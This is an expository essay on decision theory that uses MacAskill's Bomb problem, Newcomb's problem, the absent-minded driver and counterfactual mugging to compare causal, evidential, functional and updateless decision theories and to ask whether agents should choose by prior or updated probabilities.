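# Should a decision problem be judged by the probabilities in its own description?

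## The Bomb problem and the ideas needed to discuss it

Bomb is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The philosopher William MacAskill introduced it in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), a post on the online forum LessWrong, as an objection to a family of theories popular there.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, which will slowly burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, forecast the choice by running a simulation of the agent. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left. If she predicted Left, she put nothing there. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions, about the odds of correctly calling eighty coin tosses in a row. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right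 and had therefore put the bomb in Left. MacAskill adds that the agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again meet another agent or face a choice that someone has predicted. So the agent cannot justify taking Left by its reputation or by what it might gain in later encounters.

How rare this scene is depends on what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. An agent who would take Right will find the bomb and the note nearly every time, because the predictor will nearly always have predicted Right. An agent who would take Left will see the bomb only if the predictor has made an error, which has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of happening. This assumes that the simulated agent also sees a bomb, which MacAskill's wording leaves open. The problem is about what to do once the bomb is in view, which raises the question of whether the tiny chance of seeing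 it counts when we judge the choice to take Left.

MacAskill thinks a decision problem should not be judged by the probabilities in its own description. In his view, an agent certain of its situation and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the best outcome, so it should pay the $100. Abram Demski, who defends the theories MacAskill criticizes, replied beneath the essay that a decision problem needs a procedure for putting agents into it, and that the problem should be judged by that procedure's probabilities. The disagreement continues, and in July 2026 *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* again used Bomb as its opening case.

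### Expected value, updating and policies

Both sides use expected value. An act's expected value is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the general form as EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o), where U(o) is the utility of an outcome, a number for how strongly the agent prefers it, and P_A(o) is that outcome's probability if the agent does A. The discussion below uses dollars in place of utility.

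Suppose a traveller has paid $1,000 for a trip and has a 10% chance of having to cancel. Insurance that covers the full price costs $60. Without it she loses $100 on average, so buying it is the better choice. Most of the time the trip goes ahead and she has paid $60 for nothing, but few people would conclude that she chose badly.

The 10% is a prior probability, one that holds before she observes anything relevant. Now let her hear the weather forecast before she decides about the insurance, and let the four possible combinations have these chances:

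- storm warning, trip cancelled: 8%
- storm warning, trip goes ahead: 12%
- no warning, trip cancelled: 2%
- no warning, trip goes ahead: 78%

The standard rule for learning from evidence is conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that the agent sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to one. After a warning, the last two lines go to zero and the 8% and 12% become 40% and 60%, so the traveller's probability of cancelling is 40%. Without a warning it is 2.5%. At $60 for $1,000 of cover, insurance is worth buying on average whenever the chance of cancelling exceeds 6%, so she should buy it after a warning and not otherwise.

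Buying insurance on a particular morning is an act. A policy, in the sense used here, is a rule that gives an act for every observation the agent might make. The traveller has four policies. Their average costs under the prior are $60 for always buying, $100 for never buying, $32 for buying only after a warning, and $128 for buying only without one. The cheapest policy contains exactly the acts she would choose if she updated first and then decided. The two methods agree because the weather does not depend on her policy, so improving her response to one forecast cannot make another forecast more likely.

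The agreement can fail once her policy affects what she gets to observe. Suppose an insurer sends the $60 bill after the travel date and can't enforce it, but can tell almost without error which customers would pay, and covers only those. Ignoring the forecasts, a traveller who would pay even after an uneventful trip loses $60 each time, while one who would refuse gets no cover and loses about $100 on average. But when a traveller is home after a good holiday and has the bill, her updated probability of having had to cancel is zero, and refusing saves her $60. A traveller who would refuse will hardly ever be in this position, because the insurer will hardly ever have covered her. Bomb has the same structure, but with a far worse loss in place of the $60.

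### Newcomb's problem and four theories

Problems of this kind derive from Newcomb's problem, which Nozick (1969) published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-box") or both boxes ("two-box"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to one-box. Nozick's agent has "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Later writers usually give a figure for her accuracy, such as the 99% in Yudkowsky and Soares's (2017) *Functional Decision Theory*.

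*Causal decision theory (CDT)* directs the agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The million is either in the opaque box or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If q is the agent's probability that it is there, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of q. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so the CDT agent usually leaves with $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives causal decision theorists' reply that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, but the act of one-boxing is still irrational.

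*Evidential decision theory (EDT)* directs the agent to choose the act with the highest expected value, treating the act as evidence and using ordinary conditional probabilities. Given one-boxing, the million is there with probability 99%, so the expected value is $990,000. Given two-boxing, the probability is 1% and the expected value is $11,000, so the EDT agent one-boxes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works through a case with a 75% accurate predictor, where one-boxing still leads by $750,000 to $251,000. With these payoffs, the break-even accuracy is 50.05%. The usual objection to EDT is that it counts too many correlations. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple EDT agent who would enjoy smoking still abstains, because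 smoking would be evidence of having the lesion.

Under *functional decision theory (FDT)*, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that function is computed, including inside a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work they must give the same answer to the same sum. When the FDT agent imagines two-boxing, it therefore imagines that the predictor foresaw this, so it compares the same $990,000 for one-boxing with $11,000 for two-boxing, and one-boxes. The lesion does not compute the agent's decision function, so the FDT agent smokes in that problem. FDT's weak point is that the agent must imagine its function giving different outputs. A given function has only one output on a given input, so every alternative is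 logically impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory general account of how to reason about such cases.

Under *updateless decision theory (UDT)*, an agent follows the policy with the highest prior expected value, even after it has observed something. Wei Dai introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which describes an agent as a program that receives its memories and sensations as input and returns an output. For each possible output, the program works out how all the worlds it cares about would run, then returns the output with the highest expected utility across all of them. It does not set the probabilities of worlds ruled out by its observations to zero and rescale the rest. Worlds that its output cannot affect make no difference to the comparison. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the aim as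 finding the best policy, meaning the best mapping from observations to actions, across a probability distribution over world-histories. In Newcomb's problem, the UDT agent one-boxes.

Bomb divides the four theories in a different place, because EDT changes sides.

| Theory | Probabilities used after an observation | What connects the choice with the prediction | Newcomb's problem | Bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
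| CDT | Updated | Only causal influence, so nothing | Two boxes | Right |
| EDT | Updated | Any remaining correlation | One box | Right |
| FDT | Not conditioned on the observation | The shared decision function | One box | Left |
| UDT | Prior | The logical consequences of the agent's output | One box | Left |

UDT's answer of Left again assumes that the simulated agent sees a bomb.

### Which probabilities, and which connection?

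The two middle columns of the table cover two separate questions that people often confuse when they argue about Bomb. One is whether the agent should judge its options by the prior or by updated probabilities. The other is whether its choice can be connected with a prediction that the choice does not cause.

Newcomb's problem isolates the question about connection, because CDT and EDT disagree even though the agent learns nothing about the prediction before choosing and so has nothing to update on. The question about probabilities arises when both boxes are transparent. In this variant, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the predictor fills the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent does see both full, CDT and EDT agree on two-boxing, for $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. EDT accepts non-causal correlations,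 but once the agent has updated on seeing the million, no correlation remains for it to use. *Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) describes both theories as starting from a state of mind that already includes the contents of the box. An FDT agent does not condition on what it sees. It expects about $990,000 from a procedure that one-boxes on seeing a full box and about $11,000 from one that two-boxes, so it leaves the $1,000.

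Someone who judges by the prior must still choose between causal and evidential reasoning. Cooper and colleagues define the *ex ante* view as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. They adopt an evidential version, but note that there is also a causal version, whose advice depends on the time chosen. If the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, a causal planner at any later date will plan to two-box, because the plan can't affect the prediction. A causal planner who could commit before the prediction would one-box, because the commitment would cause the million to be there.

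Suppose a planner in Bomb uses the prior but treats the forecast as fixed, with some chance p that it was Right. Planning to take Left on seeing the bomb then carries a chance p of burning to death, while planning to take Right carries a chance p of losing $100, so Right is better for any p above zero. The failure rate supports taking Left only if the agent's policy also makes a difference to how likely the bomb is, either causally, through a commitment made before the simulation, or through the link that FDT and UDT posit between the agent and its simulated copy. Counting non-causal links, as EDT does, does not lead to Left either if the agent has already updated on the bomb.

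Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, likewise treat policy selection and reasoning about logical alternatives as two distinct insights. However, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* places theories on a grid with separate axes for such questions and reports theorems that rule out some combinations, so an answer on one axis can restrict the answers available on another. It is still useful to ask which of the two insights an objection concerns, since MacAskill raises objections of both kinds. His complaint that FDT sends an agent knowingly to its death is an objection to ignoring what the agent has observed. His doubt that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm concerns the link with the simulation, and it would remain even if everyone agreed to judge by the prior.

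## How the procedure behind a puzzle fixes its probabilities, 1965 to 1997

Demski replied to MacAskill that a decision problem needs a procedure for putting agents into it. Writers on probability puzzles and games had long used a similar idea, for reasons unrelated to predictors.

The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem, which goes back to a 1975 letter from the statistician Steve Selvin to *The American Statistician*. In its usual form, a car is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host opens door 3, which hides a goat, and offers to let her switch to door 2.

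Suppose the contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, always opens a losing door she has not picked, tossing a coin if he has two to choose from. In 600 games, the car will be behind each door about 200 times. The host opens door 3 in about 100 of the games where the car is behind door 1, and in all of the roughly 200 where it is behind door 2, because he has no other choice. So he opens door 3 in about 300 games, and switching to door 2 wins about 200 of them, a chance of 2/3.

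Now suppose the host has forgotten where the car is and opens door 2 or door 3 at random. He opens door 3 about half the time wherever the car is, so he again opens it in about 300 games. He reveals the car in about 100 of these and a goat in the other 200. In those 200 games, the car is behind door 1 as often as door 2, so switching wins with probability 1/2. Another host might open a door only when the contestant has already picked the car. She would see the same goat as with the other hosts, but switching would always lose.

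The psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and Ruma Falk discussed several puzzles of this sort in *Some Teasers Concerning Conditional Probabilities* (1982). One asks for the probability that a father of two, seen walking with his son, has another boy. If he chose at random which child to take, the probability is 1/2. If he takes a son whenever he has one, it is 1/3, because three of the four equally likely combinations of older and younger child include a boy, and only one of those three has two boys. Bar-Hillel and Falk concluded that a solver has to model how the information came about, as well as the information itself.

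Glenn Shafer, a statistician, turned this into a condition on updating in *Conditional Probability* (1985). He called for a protocol, a rule set in advance for what a person may learn at each step. Without one, he argued, nothing justifies conditionalizing on news. He discussed a puzzle that John Freund had published in 1965. Someone deals two cards from a pack of four: the ace and two of spades and the ace and two of hearts. Five of the six possible hands contain an ace, and one of those five contains both, so a listener who hears that there is at least one ace should give "both" a probability of 1/5. The dealer then adds that the hand contains the ace of spades. Three hands do, so the probability seems to rise to 1/3. This is odd, because any ace must have some suit. The probability is 1/3 if the protocol was to report whether the hand contains the ace of spades, but it stays at 1/5 if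 the protocol was to name the suit of an ace, chosen at random when there are two.

These results do not favour either side in the dispute over Bomb. The contestant can update on the goat or work out which policy wins most often. If the host knows where the car is, she will switch whichever method she uses. She needs to know the procedure because seeing the goat leaves her unsure where the car is. The agent in Bomb has no such doubt, because the box is open and the bomb is in Left with probability one under any procedure that could have brought the agent there. Someone who judges an act only by the probabilities that remain after the observation can accept everything Shafer wrote about protocols and still ignore the predictor's failure rate.

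### Levi and the reliable predictor

Newcomb's problem has a similar gap. Suppose its predictor is 90% reliable. Levi (1978), in *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975, distinguished a predictor's reliability given the choice (the chance that she predicted one-boxing if the agent one-boxes) from her reliability given the prediction (the chance that the agent one-boxes if she predicted it). The usual description does not specify which of these is 90%, so it does not fix the joint distribution of choices and predictions.

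Much can depend on this. Suppose Ann and Beth have each made 100,000 predictions, and each was right exactly 90,000 times.

| Prediction and choice | Ann's players, per 100,000 | Beth's players, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted one box, took one box | 9 | 9,000 |
| Predicted one box, took two | 1 | 9,000 |
| Predicted two boxes, took one | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Predicted two boxes, took two | 89,991 | 81,000 |

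Ann's predictions were right nine times in ten, whether she predicted one-boxing or two-boxing. But she hardly ever predicted one-boxing, so only 9 of the 10,008 people who took one box in her games found the million. Beth correctly predicted the choices of nine in ten one-boxers and nine in ten two-boxers, but only half of her one-box predictions were right.

EDT evaluates each choice using the probability of the million given that choice. For an agent who considers herself a typical player of Beth's game, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. In Ann's game the figures are $899 and $1,011, so the EDT agent takes both boxes. Because the million is so large next to the thousand, this reversal occurs only if the predictor very rarely predicts one-boxing. If Ann predicted one-boxing once in 1,000 games instead of once in 10,000, with the same reliability, one-boxing would be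 worth about $8,900 and two-boxing about $1,100.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about Newcomb's problem only because it leaves this kind of structure unstated, so the two sides are solving different games. They use Bayes nets, diagrams in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. One net starts with the agent's choice, and the predictor's skill determines the chance of each prediction given that choice. An agent who sets her chance of one-boxing to 100% then almost always finds the million. The other net starts with the prediction and adds the chance of each choice given that prediction. Since the agent can't see the prediction, she can't make her choice vary with it, so the two are independent and taking both boxes adds $1,000.

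That explanation of why people two-box is probably too simple. A causal decision theorist can accept Beth's whole table, including the correlation, and still take both boxes, reasoning that taking one box does not put any money in it. An EDT agent can work out what to do from the complete distribution, but the distribution does not establish whether to reason as EDT does.

### Game trees and Selten's requirement

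Game theorists have a standard way to write out a procedure in full, called a game tree. The tree starts at a single point and branches at every move, and each path ends in a payoff. At each branching point, either chance moves, with stated probabilities, or a player does. Points that the player cannot tell apart form an *information set*, and her policy must contain the same instruction for all of them. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) define a one-player version called an extensive decision problem.

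The tree for the Monty Hall problem depends on how the host chooses which door to open. Once the contestant has picked door 1 and seen a goat behind door 3, her information set contains two points, since the car could be behind door 1 or door 2. If the host knows where the car is and avoids it, the paths to these points have probabilities 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 and 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, respectively. If he opens one of the other two doors at random, each path has probability 1/6.

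A plan for a game tree includes instructions for points that the player will never reach if she follows it. Judged from the start, those instructions don't affect her payoff, so a plan can be best at the start and still contain a terrible instruction. In 1965, the German economist Reinhard Selten excluded such plans by requiring a plan to be best from every later point where a self-contained remainder of the game begins, including points that the plan itself prevents. Game theorists now call this requirement subgame perfection.

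A shop that has a town to itself earns $200,000 a year. If a rival opens, the shop can start a price war, in which each loses $50,000, or share the market, in which case each earns $80,000. Suppose the shop plans a price war and the rival therefore stays away. As long as the rival stays away, no other plan would earn the shop more, and the price war never happens. But if the rival did open, the shop would do better by sharing, so the plan fails Selten's requirement. The plan to share meets the requirement, but a rival who foresees sharing will open, and the shop will earn $80,000 instead of $200,000.

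The usual argument for the requirement is that nothing binds the shop to its threat, so a sensible rival will not believe it. This argument is weaker if the rival can read the shop's policy directly, as a good enough predictor can. A plan to take Left on seeing the bomb fails in the same way as the price war, provided the agent can be certain where it is in the tree.

For a single player who never forgets anything, the two standards nearly always agree. Piccione and Rubinstein cite the standard result that such a player's plan is best at the start if and only if she never reaches a point that gives her reason to change it. The traveller who buys insurance after a storm warning is such a player. Chance moves in this kind of decision tree have the same probabilities whatever policy the player follows. Piccione and Rubinstein asked what happens when the player forgets.

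### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar plans his drive home. The second exit from the highway leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and on reaching one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another, so both belong to the same information set. Selten's requirement does not help here, because the second exit does not begin a self-contained remainder of the game that the driver could recognize.

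If he cannot randomize, he can plan either to exit, which brings 0, or to continue, which brings 1, so he plans to continue. He then comes to an exit. Someone who always continues passes both exits every night, so he gives each a 1/2 chance of being the one he is at, and exiting now seems worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2. He wants to change his plan, though his preferences are the same and he knew in the bar that he would come to an exit. If he then realizes that he would have reasoned the same way at the first exit and taken it, he must conclude that he is at the first exit now and should continue.

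Randomizing improves the plan but does not remove the conflict. Suppose he continues with probability p at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This is greatest when 4 − 6p = 0, so the best p is 2/3, which makes the plan worth 4/3.

Over 900 nights, a driver with this policy comes to the first exit 900 times and leaves the highway there 300 times. He comes to the second exit 600 times, goes home from it 200 times and drives on to the motel 400 times. Of the 1,500 exits he sees, 900 are first exits, so when he sees one he should think there is a 0.6 chance that it is the first. For a driver who continues with probability p, the chance is 1/(1 + p), which is 1/2 if he always continues and 1 if he always exits. The contestant in the Monty Hall problem can work out where the car probably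 is before deciding what to do, but the driver has to know his own policy before he can work out where he probably is, because the policy is part of the procedure that puts him there.

When the driver reconsiders at an exit, he assigns probability a to its being the first. The expected value of continuing with probability p from then on is a(4p − 3p²) + (1 − a)(4 − 3p). With a = 0.6, keeping p at 2/3 gives 1.6, but lowering it to 1/3 gives 1.8. A driver who had planned on 1/3 would have different beliefs and would want to revise again. The only plan he would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9. That plan averages 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 1.33 from keeping to the plan he made in the bar.

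Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox because two seemingly sound principles lead to different choices. One is to keep to the best plan unless information or preferences change. The other is to maximize expected payoff at every moment, given one's beliefs then. They thought it obvious that one ought to commit to the best plan, but they had no firm view about how to resolve the conflict.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the planning stage and the action stage differ, but without paradox or inconsistency. They argued that at an exit the driver decides only what to do there. He has to take his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, while knowing that he will reason the same way there. Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit and gives a chance of 0.6 to being at the first. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4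 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first exit (a one-third chance of 4 and a two-thirds chance of 1) and 1 if he is at the second, so overall it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since neither act is better, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, accepted this as a plausible set of assumptions but not as the only one. They questioned why a man who changes his action now should treat the change as a one-off when he knows that identical circumstances may come up again. Aumann and colleagues had also complained that nobody had given an explicit scenario in which the paradox arises. Piccione and Rubinstein offered a variant in which the driver runs a program at each exit to compute his policy. After seeing the output, he may erase the program and install another, which will continue with some given probability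 at this exit and any later one. If the program's output is 2/3, he believes he accepted it at any earlier exit, and the replacement continues with probability 1/3, then the calculation above favours erasing the program. This gives him control over later exits by ordinary means, but it does not make erasing a good policy, since a driver who always erased the program at the first opportunity would average a payoff of 1.

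Other replies in the same journal also supported continuing with probability 2/3, but from incompatible assumptions. Itzhak Gilboa treated the driver as two independent agents, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. Joseph Halpern assumed that the driver reconsiders only when he first reaches an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein saw this variety as support for their main point, that the standard model does not specify when the player decides, whether he can revise a decision or whether he can randomize. A game tree specifies the driver's situation far more fully than MacAskill's description specifies Bomb, yet experts using the same tree still disagreed about what the driver was choosing.

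### Counting nights and counting exits

The driver's valuation of his plan also rises when he sees an exit, from 4/3 to 1.6, although he was certain to see one. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that he would then refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop, which he had thought fair in the bar. The first figure is an average over nights, and the second is an average over the exits he reaches. Over 900 nights the driver earns 1,200, or 4/3 a night. He reaches 1,500 exits on those nights, and averaging over them gives a higher figure because it counts the 600 nights that reach the second exit twice, and none of those nights ends in the disastrous area.

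*The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry, gives an example in which this difference affects a purchase. A passenger may buy a $30 lottery ticket that pays $100 if his journey ends at C. The chance of that is 1/4, so a single ticket bought at the start is worth $25 and is a bad buy. But sellers offer him tickets at two points, X and Y, that he can't tell apart. He reaches X on every journey and Y on half of them, and from Y the chance of ending at C is 1/2. Buying at every offer loses an average of $5 at X and gains an average of $20 at Y, for an average gain of $5 per journey. A quarter of journeys end at C, but a third of the offers come on journeys that do. Both fractions are correct, and the passenger needs to know which one his bet depends on.

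Piccione and Rubinstein had already defined two rules for beliefs in such cases. One counts visits, which gave the figure of 0.6 above. The other takes each complete history's probability at the start and divides it equally among the visits in that history. For a driver who continues with probability 1/2, the chance of being at the first exit is 2/3 by counting visits and 3/4 by dividing histories. They did not settle on either rule, but they showed that dividing histories can lose a player money. Suppose a coin toss determines whether she visits an information set once or twice. Under this rule, she gives the one-visit history a probability of 1/2 on each visit, so she accepts a bet that wins $1.10 on that history and loses $1 on the other. If someone offers her the bet at every visit, she wins $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half.

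### Later work on imperfect recall

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) combines each of these rules with a decision theory. Its causal test counts visits and lets the player change only her present act, as Aumann and colleagues did. Its evidential test divides histories and assumes that if she changes her policy here, she also changes it at every other point in the information set, past and future. The policy with the highest prior expected value passes both tests. The policy of continuing with probability 4/9 came from counting visits while also letting the driver control later exits, a combination neither test allows.

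But a policy can pass either test without being the best one. In one of their examples, a player earns 5 by choosing L, then R, then X, and 1 by choosing R straight away and then Y. Every other route earns nothing, including any that uses a third option, C. She cannot tell her first choice from the one that follows L. If she always chooses C, and would choose X if she reached the last step, she passes the causal test despite earning nothing, because no single change would earn her anything. Always choosing R and then Y passes the evidential test and earns 1. The best policy is to choose between L and R with equal chances and then take X, which earns 1.25 on average. A player who starts with a poor policy can therefore reason well at every point and still keep it. Tewolde and colleagues also show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly,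 even for trees only three moves deep with a single information set.

The guarantee that the best plan remains optimal at the action stage also depends on the player's information sets partitioning her decision points. If she cannot tell the second exit from the first, she must also be unable to tell the first from the second. But a driver might recognize the first exit when he is there and be unsure at the second. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the assumption and constructs a case in which the best plan is not optimal at the action stage.

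A plan can also conflict with a later choice even if the agent forgets nothing. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) discusses Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance case. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if a very reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was correct. A bet on "correct" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "incorrect" wins $75 or loses $25.

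| Plan | If she predicted one box | If she predicted two |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on "correct" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on "incorrect" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on "correct" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on "incorrect" | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the prediction was, taking two boxes and betting on "incorrect" pays $50 more than taking one and betting on "correct". Taking one box and betting on "incorrect" likewise pays $50 more than taking two and betting on "correct". A CDT agent choosing a whole plan would therefore avoid both plans that bet on "correct". But when it comes to bet, the agent is nearly sure that the prediction was correct, so it bets on "correct". Schwarz does not count this against CDT, because he holds that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future choices like those of another person. On this view, the merits of a plan that the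 agent cannot choose as a whole are irrelevant. Aumann and colleagues made a similar appeal to control to explain why the driver can keep to his plan, whereas Schwarz uses it to defend departing from one.

Tewolde and colleagues give another reason to study players who lack information they had elsewhere, and their case is closer to Bomb than the forgetful motorist is. Someone may simulate an agent to predict its behavior, and the real agent will then generally not know what its simulated copy knew. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, had already presented the driver problem to LessWrong readers in a post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, which used Aumann, Hart and Perry's version.

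## Choosing a policy by the prior, and the question of which prior, 2009 to 2026

An agent who would take Left in Bomb hardly ever sees the bomb, but an older puzzle sets the prior against evaluation after observation without involving a rare event. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagined Omega, an honest being that can predict what people will do. Omega tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The agent learns all this after the toss and will never see Omega again.

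Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But when the agent decides, it knows the coin landed tails, so paying only loses it $100. The same conflict arises if Omega is an imperfect predictor, as long as its accuracy is above 50.5%. If its predictions are right with probability a, paying is worth 5,000a − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − a) dollars, so paying is the better policy when a > 0.505.

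Omega asks for the money half the time whatever the agent's policy is, so a defender of paying cannot argue, as a defender of taking Left can, that the agent would almost never be in this position. The case for paying depends entirely on counting the $10,000 the agent would have received if the coin had landed the other way, even though the agent knows it did not.

CDT and EDT agents both refuse once they know the coin landed tails, though both would see the value of agreeing in advance. The entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that they differ in how late they would commit. If Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and simulating it, a CDT agent would commit only before the scan, just as it would commit only before the prediction in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent would commit at any time before it learned the result of the coin toss, as long as it thought its choice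 was correlated with the simulation's.

Supporters of UDT often describe this change of mind as dynamic inconsistency. In the comments on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Sylvester Kollin objected that an agent can foresee its refusal and plan around it, so that it never makes a plan it later breaks. Wei Dai replied that such an agent would still turn itself into one that pays, if it had the chance before the toss. That seems right, but a causal decision theorist can answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that it may be rational to acquire a disposition that later leads to irrational acts.

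Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* looked for everyday equivalents. In one, a friend spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery, picks the wrong one and asks you to repay him. Most people would, but other readers pointed out that people in this position have a friendship to protect and may want him to do the same again. He might also have handed over the winnings even to someone who would not have repaid him. Nesov's version removes these reasons for paying, and the intuition that you should pay is much weaker without them.

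EDT can recommend paying in a symmetric version of the problem without any appeal to the prior, though that version can seem to make a stronger case for choosing by the prior. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to end up with $9,900, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. An agent that has updated on heads may still take its own payment as evidence that it would have paid on tails, and so expect the reward. In Nesov's version that evidence gives the agent no reason to pay, because there is no reward to collect after tails.

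### How UDT finds its policy

Wei Dai proposed UDT in August 2009, five months after Nesov's post. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a short formal statement. The agent starts with a list of programs, each representing a way the world might work, and a utility function U over the ways these programs might run. It also has what Dai called a mathematical intuition, a function M that gives the probability of each combined history E of the programs if the agent were to follow a policy f. The agent then does the following:

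1. It lists every policy, meaning every way of assigning outputs to the inputs it might receive.
2. It scores each policy by EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summing over the histories.
3. It selects the policy with the highest score.
4. It looks at its actual input and returns the output that this policy assigns to it.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* writes counterfactual mugging as a program of this kind. With Nesov's labels for the coin, the tails run calls the agent's code with the input "tails" and deducts $100 if the output is to pay. The heads run calls Omega's prediction routine on the same code and input, and adds $10,000 if the routine predicts payment. Each run has a weight of one half, so paying scores $4,950. When the agent hears that the coin landed tails, it learns which line of the policy to carry out, but the scores do not change.

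These steps describe a revision that Dai called UDT1.1. In the original version, the agent scores only its possible outputs for the input it has received. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a case where this goes wrong. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of the agent that sees the other face chooses differently. The original agent has to guess what it would do on seeing the other face. If it thinks it would take $10 there with probability q, taking $10 now is worth 10q and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so it takes $10 whenever q exceeds 2/3. An agent that scores whole policies doesn't have to guess, and it chooses $20 on both faces.

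Despite its name, a UDT agent responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, someone draws balls without replacement from an urn of five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy by the prior is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball the agent says 4/9, as an agent that conditionalizes would. The two differ only when what the agent would do after one observation affects its payoff after another.

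Dai treated the weights on the programs as part of the agent's preferences, along with the utilities, rather than as ordinary beliefs. They express how much the agent cares about what happens in each program. This helps answer the complaint that an agent who pays is ignoring a known fact, because the agent can accept that the coin landed tails and still care about the run where it landed heads. But it also weakens the connection between the weights and the stated chance. A fair coin doesn't oblige an agent to care equally about both runs, and an agent that cares only about the run it is in will refuse to pay.

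### Slepnev's game trees

Some later writers dropped the programs and kept only the instruction to maximize prior expected value on a game tree. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) adds a third kind of node to the usual ones for chance and the player. At this node a "telepathic robot" moves according to the player's policy, whether or not she has acted on it yet. AlephNeil argued that anyone who sees no difference in principle between herself and a functionally identical automaton can replace the robot with the player, choosing from the same information set.

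In *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014), Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, modelled such problems as one-player game trees like those of Piccione and Rubinstein. The solution is the plan with the highest expected value at the start. The absent-minded driver fits this model easily, as do some problems with several decision-makers if they are treated as a single player moving several times.

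For counterfactual mugging, the tree begins with the coin toss. Tails leads to the real agent's choice, and heads leads to the choice made by Omega's simulation of the agent. The two choices share an information set. If the agent pays with probability x, the plan's expected value is 0.5 × (−100x) + 0.5 × 10,000x = 4,950x, which is greatest when x is 1.

This tree gives the same answer as UDT, but it changes the problem. Nesov's agent knows that the coin landed tails. In the tree, an agent that hears "tails" might be the simulation, running after the coin landed heads. An agent that updates and takes this possibility seriously can also favour paying, even under CDT, provided the simulation cares about the money the real agent would receive. Slepnev acknowledged that some people accept a decision point for the simulation, while others think it raises confusing questions about what an observation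 is. Anyone who insists that the agent knows where it is will reject the tree, so solving it cannot persuade them to pay.

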